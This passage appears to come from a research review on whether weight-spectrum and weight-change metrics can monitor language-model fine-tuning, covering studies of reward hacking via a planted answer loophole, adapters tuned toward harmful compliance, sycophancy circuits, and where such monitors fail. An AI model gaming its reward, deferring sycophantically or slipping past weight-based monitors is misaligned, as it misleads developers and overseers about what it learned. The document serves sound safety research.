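The argument has two gaps. First, it requires a value for μ, but the researchers consider this kind of curvature too computationally demanding to measure directly in a large reasoning model. The argument needs μ only for directions that training uses, because the gradient does not push in directions that leave the KL divergence unchanged, such as doubling a query matrix and halving the matching key matrix. Second, the bound covers only a single step. The movements it permits add up over 3,000 steps, so the bound alone cannot explain why the spectrum was still preserved at the end of training.

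The argument also does not cover DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons and never take the kind of step it describes. Small learning rates are a simpler explanation that covers both these methods and reinforcement learning. In their RLVR runs, Zhu and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of one millionth, and AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight of 0.02 would change by 15 per cent if 3,000 steps all pushed it the same way. If the steps pointed up and down at random, it would typically change by about 0.3 per cent, which is close to the overall displacement in the 3,000-update run.

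A small ΔW can rotate singular directions by a large angle. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 2 and 1.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries changes the singular values to 2.006 and 1.984, about 0.3 per cent each, but rotates the singular directions by 32 degrees. Directions are stable only when the gap between neighbouring singular values is large compared with ΔW. In the lower part of a real spectrum the gaps are tiny, so directions can change while the singular values barely change.

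### The effect on alpha

In the power-law fit, 1/(α − 1) is the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) over the tail. Suppose that alpha is 4, which makes this average 1/3, and that tuning moves every singular value in the tail by at most 0.1 per cent. The eigenvalues are squares, so each moves by at most about 0.2 per cent. In the worst case, the eigenvalue at the cutoff falls by 0.2 per cent while all the others rise by 0.2 per cent, which adds 0.004 to the average:

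α = 1 + 1/(0.3333 + 0.004) = 3.964

Movements in the opposite direction give 4.036, so alpha changes by at most about 0.036.

The nominal error of the fit is (α − 1)/√n, or 0.15 for a tail of 400 eigenvalues. This is how much alpha typically varies between separate sets of 400 eigenvalues drawn independently from the same power law. Two checkpoints of one run are nearly the same matrix and share most of that error, so a difference of 0.036 between them could be real. But it would be small compared with the uncertainty about the layer's alpha, and no published threshold is fine enough to interpret it.

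An allowance of 0.1 per cent is also generous, because the overall drift in the 3,000-update run was 0.01 per cent. With movements of that size, the same calculation gives a change in alpha of at most 0.004.

The calculation assumes that both fits start at the same eigenvalue. If WeightWatcher chooses a different cutoff for the second checkpoint, alpha can jump. A tiny change in the eigenvalues can cause this when two cutoffs fit almost equally well. A developer can prevent such jumps by fixing the number of tail eigenvalues at the start of the run. Alpha would then be reliable, but it would barely change during the run.

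### Where the spectrum does move

Supervised fine-tuning is the clearest exception, but not a consistent one. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model moved more than a thousand times as far from their shared base as the RLVR model did. By contrast, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor PPO changed the singular values of the attention matrices by more than about 0.005. The amount of training probably matters more than the method, since learning one card game requires far less change than learning the reasoning style of a much larger model.

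A model can also get worse at unfamiliar problems while its spectrum barely changes. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT (2025)* compares the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint that did best on such problems with the final one, and finds negligible differences between the singular values of their query, key and value matrices.

For distillation at 1.5 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues describe a substantial contraction of the spectrum in *ISO*, while Qi and colleagues report a cosine above 0.9999 for the same pair of models. These results can both be right if the singular values shrank by nearly the same factor, and Qi and colleagues find that the largest changes are close to a uniform rescaling. A uniform rescaling keeps the shape of the spectrum, so it would leave alpha unchanged, but it would change weighted alpha. If every singular value shrank by 10 per cent, a layer with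 an alpha of 4 would contribute 0.37 less to weighted alpha.

Vision models follow a similar pattern. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation (2026)* finds that fine-tuning generally produces relative changes below 0.03 in their spectra. The main exceptions are models pretrained on captioned images and then adapted to ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The spectrum changed most when the new task differed most from pretraining.

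Removing the KL penalty does not seem to be enough to cause a large change. SimPO does not penalise distance from a reference model, yet its plotted spectrum hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues also used no KL penalty in their RLVR runs for *The Path Not Taken*. One of these runs, on an 8-billion-parameter model, left 79.7 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 79.9 per cent in other researchers' GRPO run from the same starting model.

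A spectral metric would have the best chance of working on runs that fail at high learning rates. Zhu and colleagues tested PiSSA, a kind of low-rank adapter that starts from the largest singular directions of the pretrained matrix and so concentrates training in them. At higher learning rates, PiSSA runs often collapsed early, while ordinary adapters were more stable. In *ISO*, full training of a 4-billion-parameter model at five times the usual learning rate reached its best accuracy early and then declined. Neither paper reports how the spectrum changed in these failed runs.

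*Learning to Steer, Steering to See (2026)* offers related evidence from activations. As runs approached collapse, the activation changes produced by reinforcement learning lay increasingly in the directions in which activations vary most. The paper's method, Alpha-Stabler, detects a sustained increase and then removes that component from the gradients. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to the tail exponent alpha, and it requires running the model. In RLVR, a collapse that lowers accuracy would also tend to lower the reward, whereas reward hacking would raise it.

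Long training alone did not change the spectrum in the 3,000-update run, but what a model trains on may matter too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that models trained with RLVR usually stay so close to their starting point that a linear approximation around it predicts their behaviour well. Prolonged training on hard problems moves them further away and can make them worse at easy ones. Measuring the spectra of those models would be a good test of whether the spectrum stays the same even after this larger change.

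### Where the learning goes

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the small change in the singular values accounted for the gains from training. They kept the singular directions of the model from the 3,000-update run and restored the starting model's singular values. The resulting model kept most of the gains. Combining the new singular values with the old directions did not produce comparable gains.

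They then trained models whose singular values could not change, much as POET does in pre-training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.6 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for the best run with ordinary AdamW. No summary of these matrices' singular values could have distinguished the final model from the original, which failed most of the problems. Correlation traps were the only WeightWatcher metric that could have changed. The improvement was real, but there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't also learn an exploit without changing its singular values.

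Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on many more models. They wrote each ΔW in terms of the starting matrix's singular directions, which separates changes in the strength of existing input–output pairs from changes in how inputs and outputs are paired. They then removed the changes in strength from 25 training stages that had improved mathematics scores by at least a point. In 24 of these stages, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully tuned model's.

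The exception was again the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, which lost 20.3 points. Without the changes to its singular values, the model's responses were full of self-doubt and often never reached an answer. The word "Wait" appeared 172 times per response on average, up from 46. Singular values can therefore matter to a model's behaviour, but the one clear example comes from very heavy supervised training.

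Merging shows most directly that models with the same spectrum can have very different abilities. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues merged three specialist models, for coding, tool use and long documents, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They combined the changes in the specialists' singular directions and kept the original model's singular values in every matrix. In each specialist's field, the merged model scored between 99.5 and 106.2 per cent of that specialist's average. On questions about 64,000-token documents, it scored 76.8 per cent, while the original model, which has the same spectrum, scored 45.5 per cent.

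*Ghost in the Transformer (2025)* proposes using the large singular values of the attention matrices as a fingerprint to identify which base model someone has fine-tuned. The method relies on these values staying stable during fine-tuning, so they are a poor place to look for what the fine-tuning did.

In one experiment, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on arithmetic problems raised its accuracy on sampled answers from 50 to 89 per cent, but changed the average weight matrix by only about 0.03 per cent. Even if all of that change had gone into the singular values and spread evenly over a tail of 400 out of 1,024, an alpha of 4 would have moved by less than 0.02. Yet the activations in the last layer changed by about 25 per cent. Random noise of the same size, added to the original weights, changed the deep activations about a hundred times less. The effect of the weight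 change, ΔW, therefore depended on its direction, which can't be determined from its size or from the spectrum of the tuned weights.

The 0.03 per cent figure comes from a run without reward hacking. In a later run, the experimenter planted a bug that made the checker accept a particular wrong answer, and put that answer in the prompt. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the answer every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64 per cent to zero. The experimenter did not report how far the weights moved. At a learning rate of one millionth, five steps would change a weight of 0.02 by about 0.025 per cent, so a model may learn to use an exploit every time with very little change to its weights.

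The spectrum of ΔW also changed considerably in Liu and colleagues' adapters. The concentration under GRPO described earlier occurred without a KL penalty and at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005, a thousandfold range. At the lower rates, the singular directions of the update also rotated much faster under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning.

But some features of ΔW depend more on the starting model than on the reward. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they calculated what share of the weights that changed in either run had changed in both. In one block's query matrix, the average was 58 per cent, against 43 per cent expected by chance. When they rotated the weights of particular layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those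 layers and remained high elsewhere. A monitor based on which weights change would therefore have to allow for a pattern that appears whatever the reward.

Computing ΔW from bfloat16 checkpoints also loses many of the smallest changes to rounding. In this 16-bit format, which developers often use to store weights, a weight has to change by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent before the stored number changes. Across the RLVR models that Zhu and colleagues examined, 36 to 92 per cent of the stored weights were identical before and after training. Much of this overlap comes from the format, and it largely disappears at higher precision. A monitor based on ΔW should therefore use the 32-bit copy of the weights if the training software keeps one.

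## Whether hacked runs can be told from clean ones

Reinforcement learning barely changes the singular values of a model's full weights, so a monitor would have to look for evidence in the weight change, ΔW. Researchers disagree over whether ΔW looks different when a model is hacking its reward. Gupta's test depends on a harmful update being more concentrated than a benign one of the same size. In the experiments that come closest to checking for a difference, it appeared mainly in the directions of ΔW.

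### A planted loophole in mathematics training

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The loophole, taken from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), is that the correct answer appears in front of each question, disguised as the problem's ID. The checker looks only at the final answer, so copying the ID gets the same reward as solving the problem. The true reward is the model's score when the loophole is absent.

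Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

Deng and colleagues compared this run with a clean one by computing ΔW at steps 20 and 80 in both. For each weight matrix, they measured the cosine similarity between the leading output directions at the two steps. In the clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of matrix, which corresponds to a turn of about 37 degrees. In the hacked run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, corresponding to a turn of about 53 degrees. The gap was wider in the least stable layer of each type, where the hacked run's similarity sometimes fell below 0.1, almost a right angle.

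Even the hacked run kept much of its early direction. For comparison, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Some overlap is unavoidable because ΔW at step 80 includes the changes from the first 20 steps. If all 80 steps were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, the complete updates at the two checkpoints would still have a cosine of √(20/80) = 0.5. The leading direction alone could overlap more or less.

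A very low similarity in one layer can occur without reward hacking, because the leading direction is unstable when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the five leading directions together, so that a change in their order would not affect the result. Similarity was slightly lower in both runs, but the gap between them remained.

### Why a clean run might hold its direction

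The idea of looking for rotation comes from Cai and colleagues, who showed that the leading direction of ΔW accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. They also found that it moves along a nearly straight path during training. A linear fit between the direction at successive checkpoints and the model's accuracy had an average R² of 0.914, but a fit with thousands of coordinates and far fewer checkpoints can look good by chance. They also predicted the later state of the leading direction from early checkpoints alone, with an average error below 5 per cent, which is better evidence.

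Supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not produce this steady path, and even in reinforcement learning, not every matrix follows it. Feed-forward matrices in the middle and upper layers tended to follow the straightest paths, while attention matrices were generally less regular. Some matrices changed direction often in runs that nobody suspected of hacking. Cai and colleagues also think gradients are scattered early in training and align later, which would make step 20 a noisy reference point. A large rotation in a single attention matrix is therefore weak evidence of hacking.

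### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

Deng and colleagues compare one clean run with one hacked run and call the study preliminary. Without repeated runs from different random seeds, nobody can know how much the similarity between two clean runs varies. If it ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, a developer could not use a value of 0.6 to tell a hacked run from a clean one.

The two models also learned from different data, because only one model's prompts contained the answers. They soon also differed in how much they had left to learn. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained their models with an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. With such an algorithm, a model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer earns the same reward. If each of eight answers has a 90 per cent chance of earning the reward, all eight succeed 43 per cent of the time. At a 50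 per cent chance, all eight earn the same reward less than 1 per cent of the time. After step 50, the hacked model was therefore probably learning from a smaller and noisier set of comparisons, and this alone could have rotated ΔW.

Timing is the most serious problem for early warning. The proxy reward had levelled off by about step 50, so the comparison between steps 20 and 80 spans the period when the model learned to copy the ID. The rotation may have come before, during or after the hacking. If it became visible only at step 80, the true reward would by then have collapsed or be about to.

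Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the planted answer with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The more steps the calculation needed, the longer the model took to exploit it, although every version eventually reached a reward close to 1. This variation could settle whether the direction turns before the hacking begins, because a slower hack would leave time for many checkpoints beforehand.

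Rotation could still be worth measuring if the easier signals fail. At least two did in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' runs, where KL divergence and the length of the model's reasoning changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking. A score based on behaviour did separate the runs. To compute it, they cut the model's reasoning off at several points, forced it to answer and recorded how early it could earn the reward. A model that copies the ID can give its answer almost at once. The score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat in the clean run. Computing the score requires running the model, but the only grader needed is the reward program that training already uses.

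### Rotation without a change in behaviour

A second group, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), looked for a link between rotation and bad behaviour and did not find one. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Earlier work had reported that a rank-one adapter turns sharply when the model becomes broadly misaligned. To look for such turns, they subtracted the adapter at each step from the adapter five steps earlier and from the adapter five steps later, then took the cosine between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back.

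They saw one spike, at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not correspond to the share of misaligned answers. In later phases the direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which Cai and colleagues would not expect a steady path, and because the method measures local turns over ten steps instead of a drift over sixty. But it does show that a direction can turn repeatedly for reasons unrelated to how a model behaves.

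The same experiment also shows how easily a difference in data can mislead. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A planted answer in every prompt is a much larger difference between two datasets than answer length, so it could mislead too.

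### Changing only the reward

A better-controlled comparison keeps the prompts and the algorithm fixed and changes only the reward. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tracked the share of the gradient's energy in its 32 leading directions. Under GRPO with a working checker, that share rose throughout training. When they replaced the checker's output with random rewards, most of the rise disappeared. The share did not rise under supervised fine-tuning.

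This adds something to Liu and colleagues' finding that subtracting the group's average reward concentrates ΔW. The random-reward run used the same subtraction, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why the gradient became more concentrated as training went on. (The gradient at one step and the accumulated ΔW are different matrices, so both findings can hold.)

Chen and colleagues did not test a reward that the model could exploit. A random reward gives the model nothing consistent to learn, but copying the disguised ID earns the reward on every problem. A model learning to copy the ID would presumably have gradients that agree with each other at least as well as those of a model learning mathematics. Concentration may therefore be evidence that a reward is consistent, but not that it rewards the right thing.

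### Confining training to trusted directions

Deng and colleagues went on to intervene, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two runs. They first trained the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data and decomposed the resulting weight change. They kept its K leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

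U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. With K = 1, Λ is simply 1. If the trusted direction is (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the projected gradient has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). Training can then change what the layer writes along the trusted direction and nothing else. The method, called trusted-direction gradient alignment, leaves the input side free, so the model can still learn new conditions under which to write it.

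The table gives the true reward for each method. Gradient regularization penalizes large or unstable gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization favors solutions that still perform well when the weights change slightly.

| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
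| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, the projected runs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, while the three other methods scored zero. This is good evidence that, in this setting, the direction of the update affects how soon the model finds the exploit.

The projection's advantage looks smaller when compared with the peak of ordinary training. A developer who measured the true reward and stopped at the right moment would have scored 0.505 without projection, between 1.7 and 3.6 points below the projected runs' peaks. If each score comes from all 1,498 held-out problems, its standard error is about 1.3 points. The projection mainly protects developers who don't know when to stop training.

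That protection may also be temporary. Each training step used 2,048 answers, eight for each of 256 prompts, so two passes through the data ended at about step 190. The runs with five and ten trusted directions stayed unhacked only until about step 200. The scores in the table's last column therefore come from just before their protection began to fail. Only the run with one trusted direction went the full 400 steps without saturating its proxy reward.

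The late failures count against a monitor based on output directions, because those runs moved towards the exploit even though every gradient stayed within directions learned from clean data. An optimizer that rescales each weight separately, as AdamW does, could have moved the weights partly outside those directions. Otherwise, the model must have learned to hack by changing which inputs trigger the trusted outputs. Ye and colleagues offer some support for looking at the input side. When they trained rank-one adapters with GRPO, the adapters matched the leading output direction of a fully trained ΔW better than its leading input direction. They suggest that the input side holds a more complex reorganization of features from the context. Copying the number before the question depends on a feature of this kind.

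Deng and colleagues' experiment does not separate the effect of using clean data from the effect of restricting training. Confining training to ten random output directions might also delay an exploit, because the model would have less freedom to learn anything. Restriction can also improve scores without clean data. Chen and colleagues' optimizer, Ares, keeps only the leading directions of each gradient, and it raised the average mathematics score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 22.2 to 27.2 per cent. Restriction alone could also explain some of the higher peaks in the table. A run with random directions, and another with each gradient's own leading directions, would show how much the clean data contributed.

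The projection also needs clean data. In this experiment, the researchers knew where the loophole was and could remove it. A developer who can assemble examples free of an unknown exploit could use some of them as a held-out evaluation.

### Thirty-eight adapters with known objectives

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether ΔW shows what a model was trained to do. Paul fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance, and trained 38 rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

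| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised tuning on preferred answers | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO, preferring the more harmful answer | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO, preferring the less helpful answer | 15.3% |
| Steering | 10 | Directions computed from activations and inserted into the adapter without training | No coherent answers |
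| Left over from a pilot | 4 | DPO | Not in the main analyses |

Paul computed measures of magnitude, shape and direction for each matrix. The magnitude measures included the overall size of ΔW and its spectral norm, and the shape measures included stable rank and the entropy of the singular values. The direction measures were the cosines between the leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a simple classifier on 23 adapters and used it to classify another 11.

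The classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00, and every pair of groups perfectly. The hardest pair was inverted harmlessness against inverted helpfulness, since both groups came from DPO with the same settings. Direction mattered most, with coefficients that were on average ten times as large as those for shape and thirty times those for magnitude.

The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. After learning to tell DPO adapters from healthy ones, it gave every steering adapter a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. But the steering adapters made the model produce repetitive nonsense at every strength Paul tried. A small safety classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of this output unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 responses.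 The result shows that the monitor can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of adapter, but not how it would rate a working model trained with PPO or GRPO.

### Why size follows training time and direction follows the objective

The size of ΔW rose steadily with the number of DPO steps in almost every matrix. When Paul compared the two inverted objectives at the same step count, the sizes of their ΔW matched. This is largely because the learning rate mostly sets the size of AdamW's steps, so two runs with the same settings and length tend to move the weights about as far.

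The objective determines which way they move. In DPO the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the gradient of the loss for one comparison is initially

−(β/2) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

Swapping the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l only reverses the sign of the first gradient, so, ignoring weight decay, the first update on inverted preferences is exactly the negative of the first update on the original ones. ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values, and so the same size, spectral norm and stable rank. After this first step, no summary of the spectrum of ΔW could distinguish a model learning to refuse harmful requests from one learning to comply. The output directions alone could not distinguish them either, because a singular value decomposition fixes the signs of each input and output direction only as a pair. The two runs' updates stop being exact negatives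 after the first step.

Paul's analysis of the complete weight changes keeps those signs. The direction along which the DPO adapters varied most accounted for 20.6 per cent of their variation. It separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no correlation with the number of steps (−0.06). The next direction correlated with the number of steps (0.59) and did not separate the objectives.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, reached a similar result by swapping parts between adapters. They trained two rank-64 adapters from the same base model using DPO, one mostly on short extraction tasks and the other mostly on multi-step reasoning. They then combined the 16 leading directions of one adapter with the remaining directions of the other. Each mixture behaved most like the adapter that supplied its leading directions. Summaries of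 the spectrum's shape were much less informative. In a separate run, the typical effective rank stayed between about 41.5 and 43.6 from step 31 to step 837.

Paul's pilot shows most clearly how such summaries can mislead. It compared three healthy adapters with four trained on inverted harmlessness preferences for 50, 150, 300 and 600 steps. At 600 steps, the overall size, effective rank and stable rank of ΔW were all within 4 per cent of the healthy average, yet behaviour had diverged the most. Paul describes this as convergence, but size kept rising with training, so the 600-step adapter may have been passing through the healthy range. Either way, a monitor that flagged unusual values would have rated the adapters whose behaviour had changed less as more suspicious. A classifier that used the same kinds of statistics layer by layer still separated the two groups, though with only seven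 adapters.

### What the perfect scores measure

The AUC of 1.00 comes from very small test sets. For the two inverted objectives, the test set contained five adapters. If three came from one group and two from the other, there are six pairs to rank, and a random ordering would be perfect one time in ten. This split also fits Paul's AUCs of 0.83 for value matrices alone, which is five pairs out of six, and 0.50 for query matrices alone, which is three out of six. Paul suggests that query matrices can be used to detect that something changed, and value matrices to identify what changed. With this split, the evidence for that distinction is a difference of two pairs of adapters.

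The test adapters were not very independent of the training adapters either. All the DPO runs used the same random seed and 200 training examples, so adapters with the same objective were probably close to snapshots of a single run at different lengths. With eight examples per step, the longest run went through its data 80 times. A classifier could succeed by recognizing which 200 examples an adapter had seen, without detecting anything about harmlessness or helpfulness in general. Adapters trained on new samples of preferences with new seeds would test this.

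The healthy adapters in the comparison all came from supervised tuning, while the adapters with inverted preferences came from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two training methods apart. To rule this out, Paul would need a group trained by DPO on the original preferences, which the experiment lacks.

Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful compliance. But the score was close to a yes-or-no label, near 0.001 for healthy adapters and near 0.999 for DPO adapters. With ten adapters in one group and fourteen in the other, a label that recorded only the training method could reach a correlation of 0.85 if every DPO adapter complied more often than every healthy one. Paul acknowledges that the 0.72 correlation mostly reflects which side of the classifier's boundary an adapter is on.

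Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the size of ΔW predicted harmful compliance with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The number of training steps, which a developer already knows, predicted it about as well, with a rank correlation of 0.986.

Above all, training on inverted preferences is not reward hacking. Paul's models learned the bad behavior their training data was designed to teach. A model that hacks its reward learns something its developers didn't intend, from data and a reward that looked reasonable. The developers already know which data they used. They need to know whether the model learned the intended skill or an exploit from it, and no pair of Paul's adapters differs in that way.

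### The test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have compared alpha or the spectral norm with a measured true-reward curve as a language model over-optimizes. Deng and colleagues measured such a curve, but the only result they report for the weights is the similarity of leading directions between two checkpoints. No one has checked Gupta's critical rank against hacked and clean runs either.

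Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether the spectrum distinguishes hacked runs from clean ones. They damaged preference data by giving some prompts the pair of answers that belonged to another prompt. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this to every prompt, but they acknowledge that they did not track how the spectrum changed. Shuffled answers also resemble Loftus's random labels more than an exploit, because they give the model no consistent rule to learn.

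*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies heavy tails in preference tuning, but in the distribution of rewards rather than the spectra of weight matrices. Its alpha is the order of a Rényi divergence, a generalization of KL divergence. Its experiments show that frequent measurement is practical. Training with GRPO ran for up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

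Saving the weights at each of those evaluations would provide most of the data for a direct test. Researchers could compute alpha and the spectral norm for the full weights, and the spectral norm, stable rank and leading directions for ΔW, then compare each with the true reward at the same step. The signal in the full weights should be very small, given the drift that Zhu and colleagues measured. For ΔW, the most informative runs would have the same prompts and loophole but differ in whether the model happened to find the loophole.

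## Whether the metrics track sycophancy and loss of capability

Researchers can define and score sycophancy and loss of capability without knowing which proxy reward caused them, so both are easier to study than reward hacking in general. Several groups have found links between these failures and the singular directions of weight matrices. Most studied finished models or supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how far the links hold during preference tuning.

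### A single matrix that controls deference

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, 2026) examined 11 open instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, the leading singular directions of one feed-forward matrix strongly influenced whether the model deferred to a user's false opinion. The more Noël weakened the leading direction of that matrix, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, the less often the model chose the user's answer in a forced choice. Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that the sycophancy rate fell by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

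A forced choice can exaggerate such an effect. If the edit damages a model so badly that it picks at random between two answers, its rate of agreement with users could fall 40 points, from 90 to 50 per cent, with no gain in honesty. Random choice can't explain the largest fall, though, because a drop of 77 points has to end at 23 per cent or lower, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Noël found that heavy compression harms other abilities, but in one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

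To choose the layer, Noël computes a signal-to-noise ratio from the singular values of each one. *Spectrum* (2024), a tool that selects layers for fine-tuning, uses a ratio of this kind, although Noël's may differ in detail:

SNR = (sum of singular values above ε) / (sum of singular values below ε)

The threshold ε separates signal from noise and comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the singular values are 6, 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and ε is 2, the values above ε sum to 10 and those below it sum to 3, so the ratio is 10/3, or 3.33. *Spectrum* then divides this ratio by the largest singular value, 6, which gives 0.56.

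Noël also uses the ratio to limit the strength of the edit, which should be far below 1/SNR, and classifies models as localized, weakly localized or distributed by how the ratio varies across layers. Editing one layer should work only when the behaviour is localized enough. Mistral-7B-v0.3, the exception among the 11 models, supports this. Its singular values indicated in advance that compliance was spread across the spectrum, and the edit failed. But this is only one model, so the prediction that single-layer edits fail in distributed models has had little testing.

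Noël can choose the layer and strength of the edit from the weights alone, but measuring how often the model defers to users still requires prompting it and checking its answers.

### Where sycophancy is and how much of it there is

A method that locates sycophancy may give the same result throughout preference tuning, so a developer may not be able to use it to monitor whether sycophancy is growing. Suppose tuning changes every singular value by at most 0.1 per cent, the generous allowance used earlier for alpha. The ratio of 3.33 in the example could then rise to 3.34 at most, unless a singular value crossed the threshold. It would stay close to 3.33 whether the model became sycophantic or stopped being so.

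Noël's edits show that a change in singular values alone can alter sycophancy. But the edits change the leading value deliberately, and by much more than reinforcement learning has changed singular values in measured runs. A useful experiment would track the leading singular value of the chosen matrix during preference tuning and compare it with the sycophancy rate.

There is some direct evidence that the amount of sycophancy a model shows can change without a change in where it is located in the network. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* traces sycophancy to a group of attention heads, the units that move information from one token to another, and finds that the same heads are involved when a model lies. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while factual accuracy only went from 69 to 70 per cent. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, sycophancy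 fell tenfold, but the shared heads persisted. Training against sycophancy with DPO reduced it by 46 to 93 per cent in two models. The researchers conclude that alignment training masks the circuit without removing it.

This is some of the little evidence here that comes from preference tuning itself, and it is discouraging for a monitor that relies on where in the model a behaviour arises. Much the same heads were responsible in both Llama models, despite a tenfold difference in behaviour. The experiments relied on running the models, so they don't rule out a difference in the weights that another metric could detect.

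### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and several kinds of sycophancy

Noël's feed-forward matrix and these attention heads are different parts of the network. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared both kinds of component in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied cases in which a model answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize this behaviour from activations, then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had learned.

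In Gemma, a probe on feed-forward activations recognized sycophancy with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy. Steering along the feed-forward direction lowered the accuracy of the model's second answers from 42.6 to 39.6 per cent, while steering a few attention heads in the middle layers raised it to 53.6 per cent. A component can therefore be useful for detecting a behaviour without being useful for controlling it, though monitoring requires only detection.

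The disagreement with Noël may be smaller than it looks. Attention heads could pass the user's objection to a feed-forward matrix that turns it into agreement, in which case editing either could work. The edits also differ, since one adds a vector to activations and the other weakens a direction already in the weights. The model may use different mechanisms to give in after an objection and to choose an answer the user has already endorsed. Applying both edits to the same models and prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

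"Sycophancy" also covers several behaviours, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three: agreeing with a claim the model knows to be false, agreeing with a true claim, and flattering the user. They found a direction in the activations for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation without it from the average with it. The directions for false and true agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (cosine about 0.07). The direction for flattery stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Adding the direction for one behaviour to the activations changed that behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

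The choice of layer therefore matters when looking for sycophancy in ΔW. In an early layer, a stronger agreement direction could mean that the model now agrees more with everyone, including users who are right. The size or stable rank of ΔW would be even less specific to sycophancy.

### Recognizing a sycophantic model from its weights

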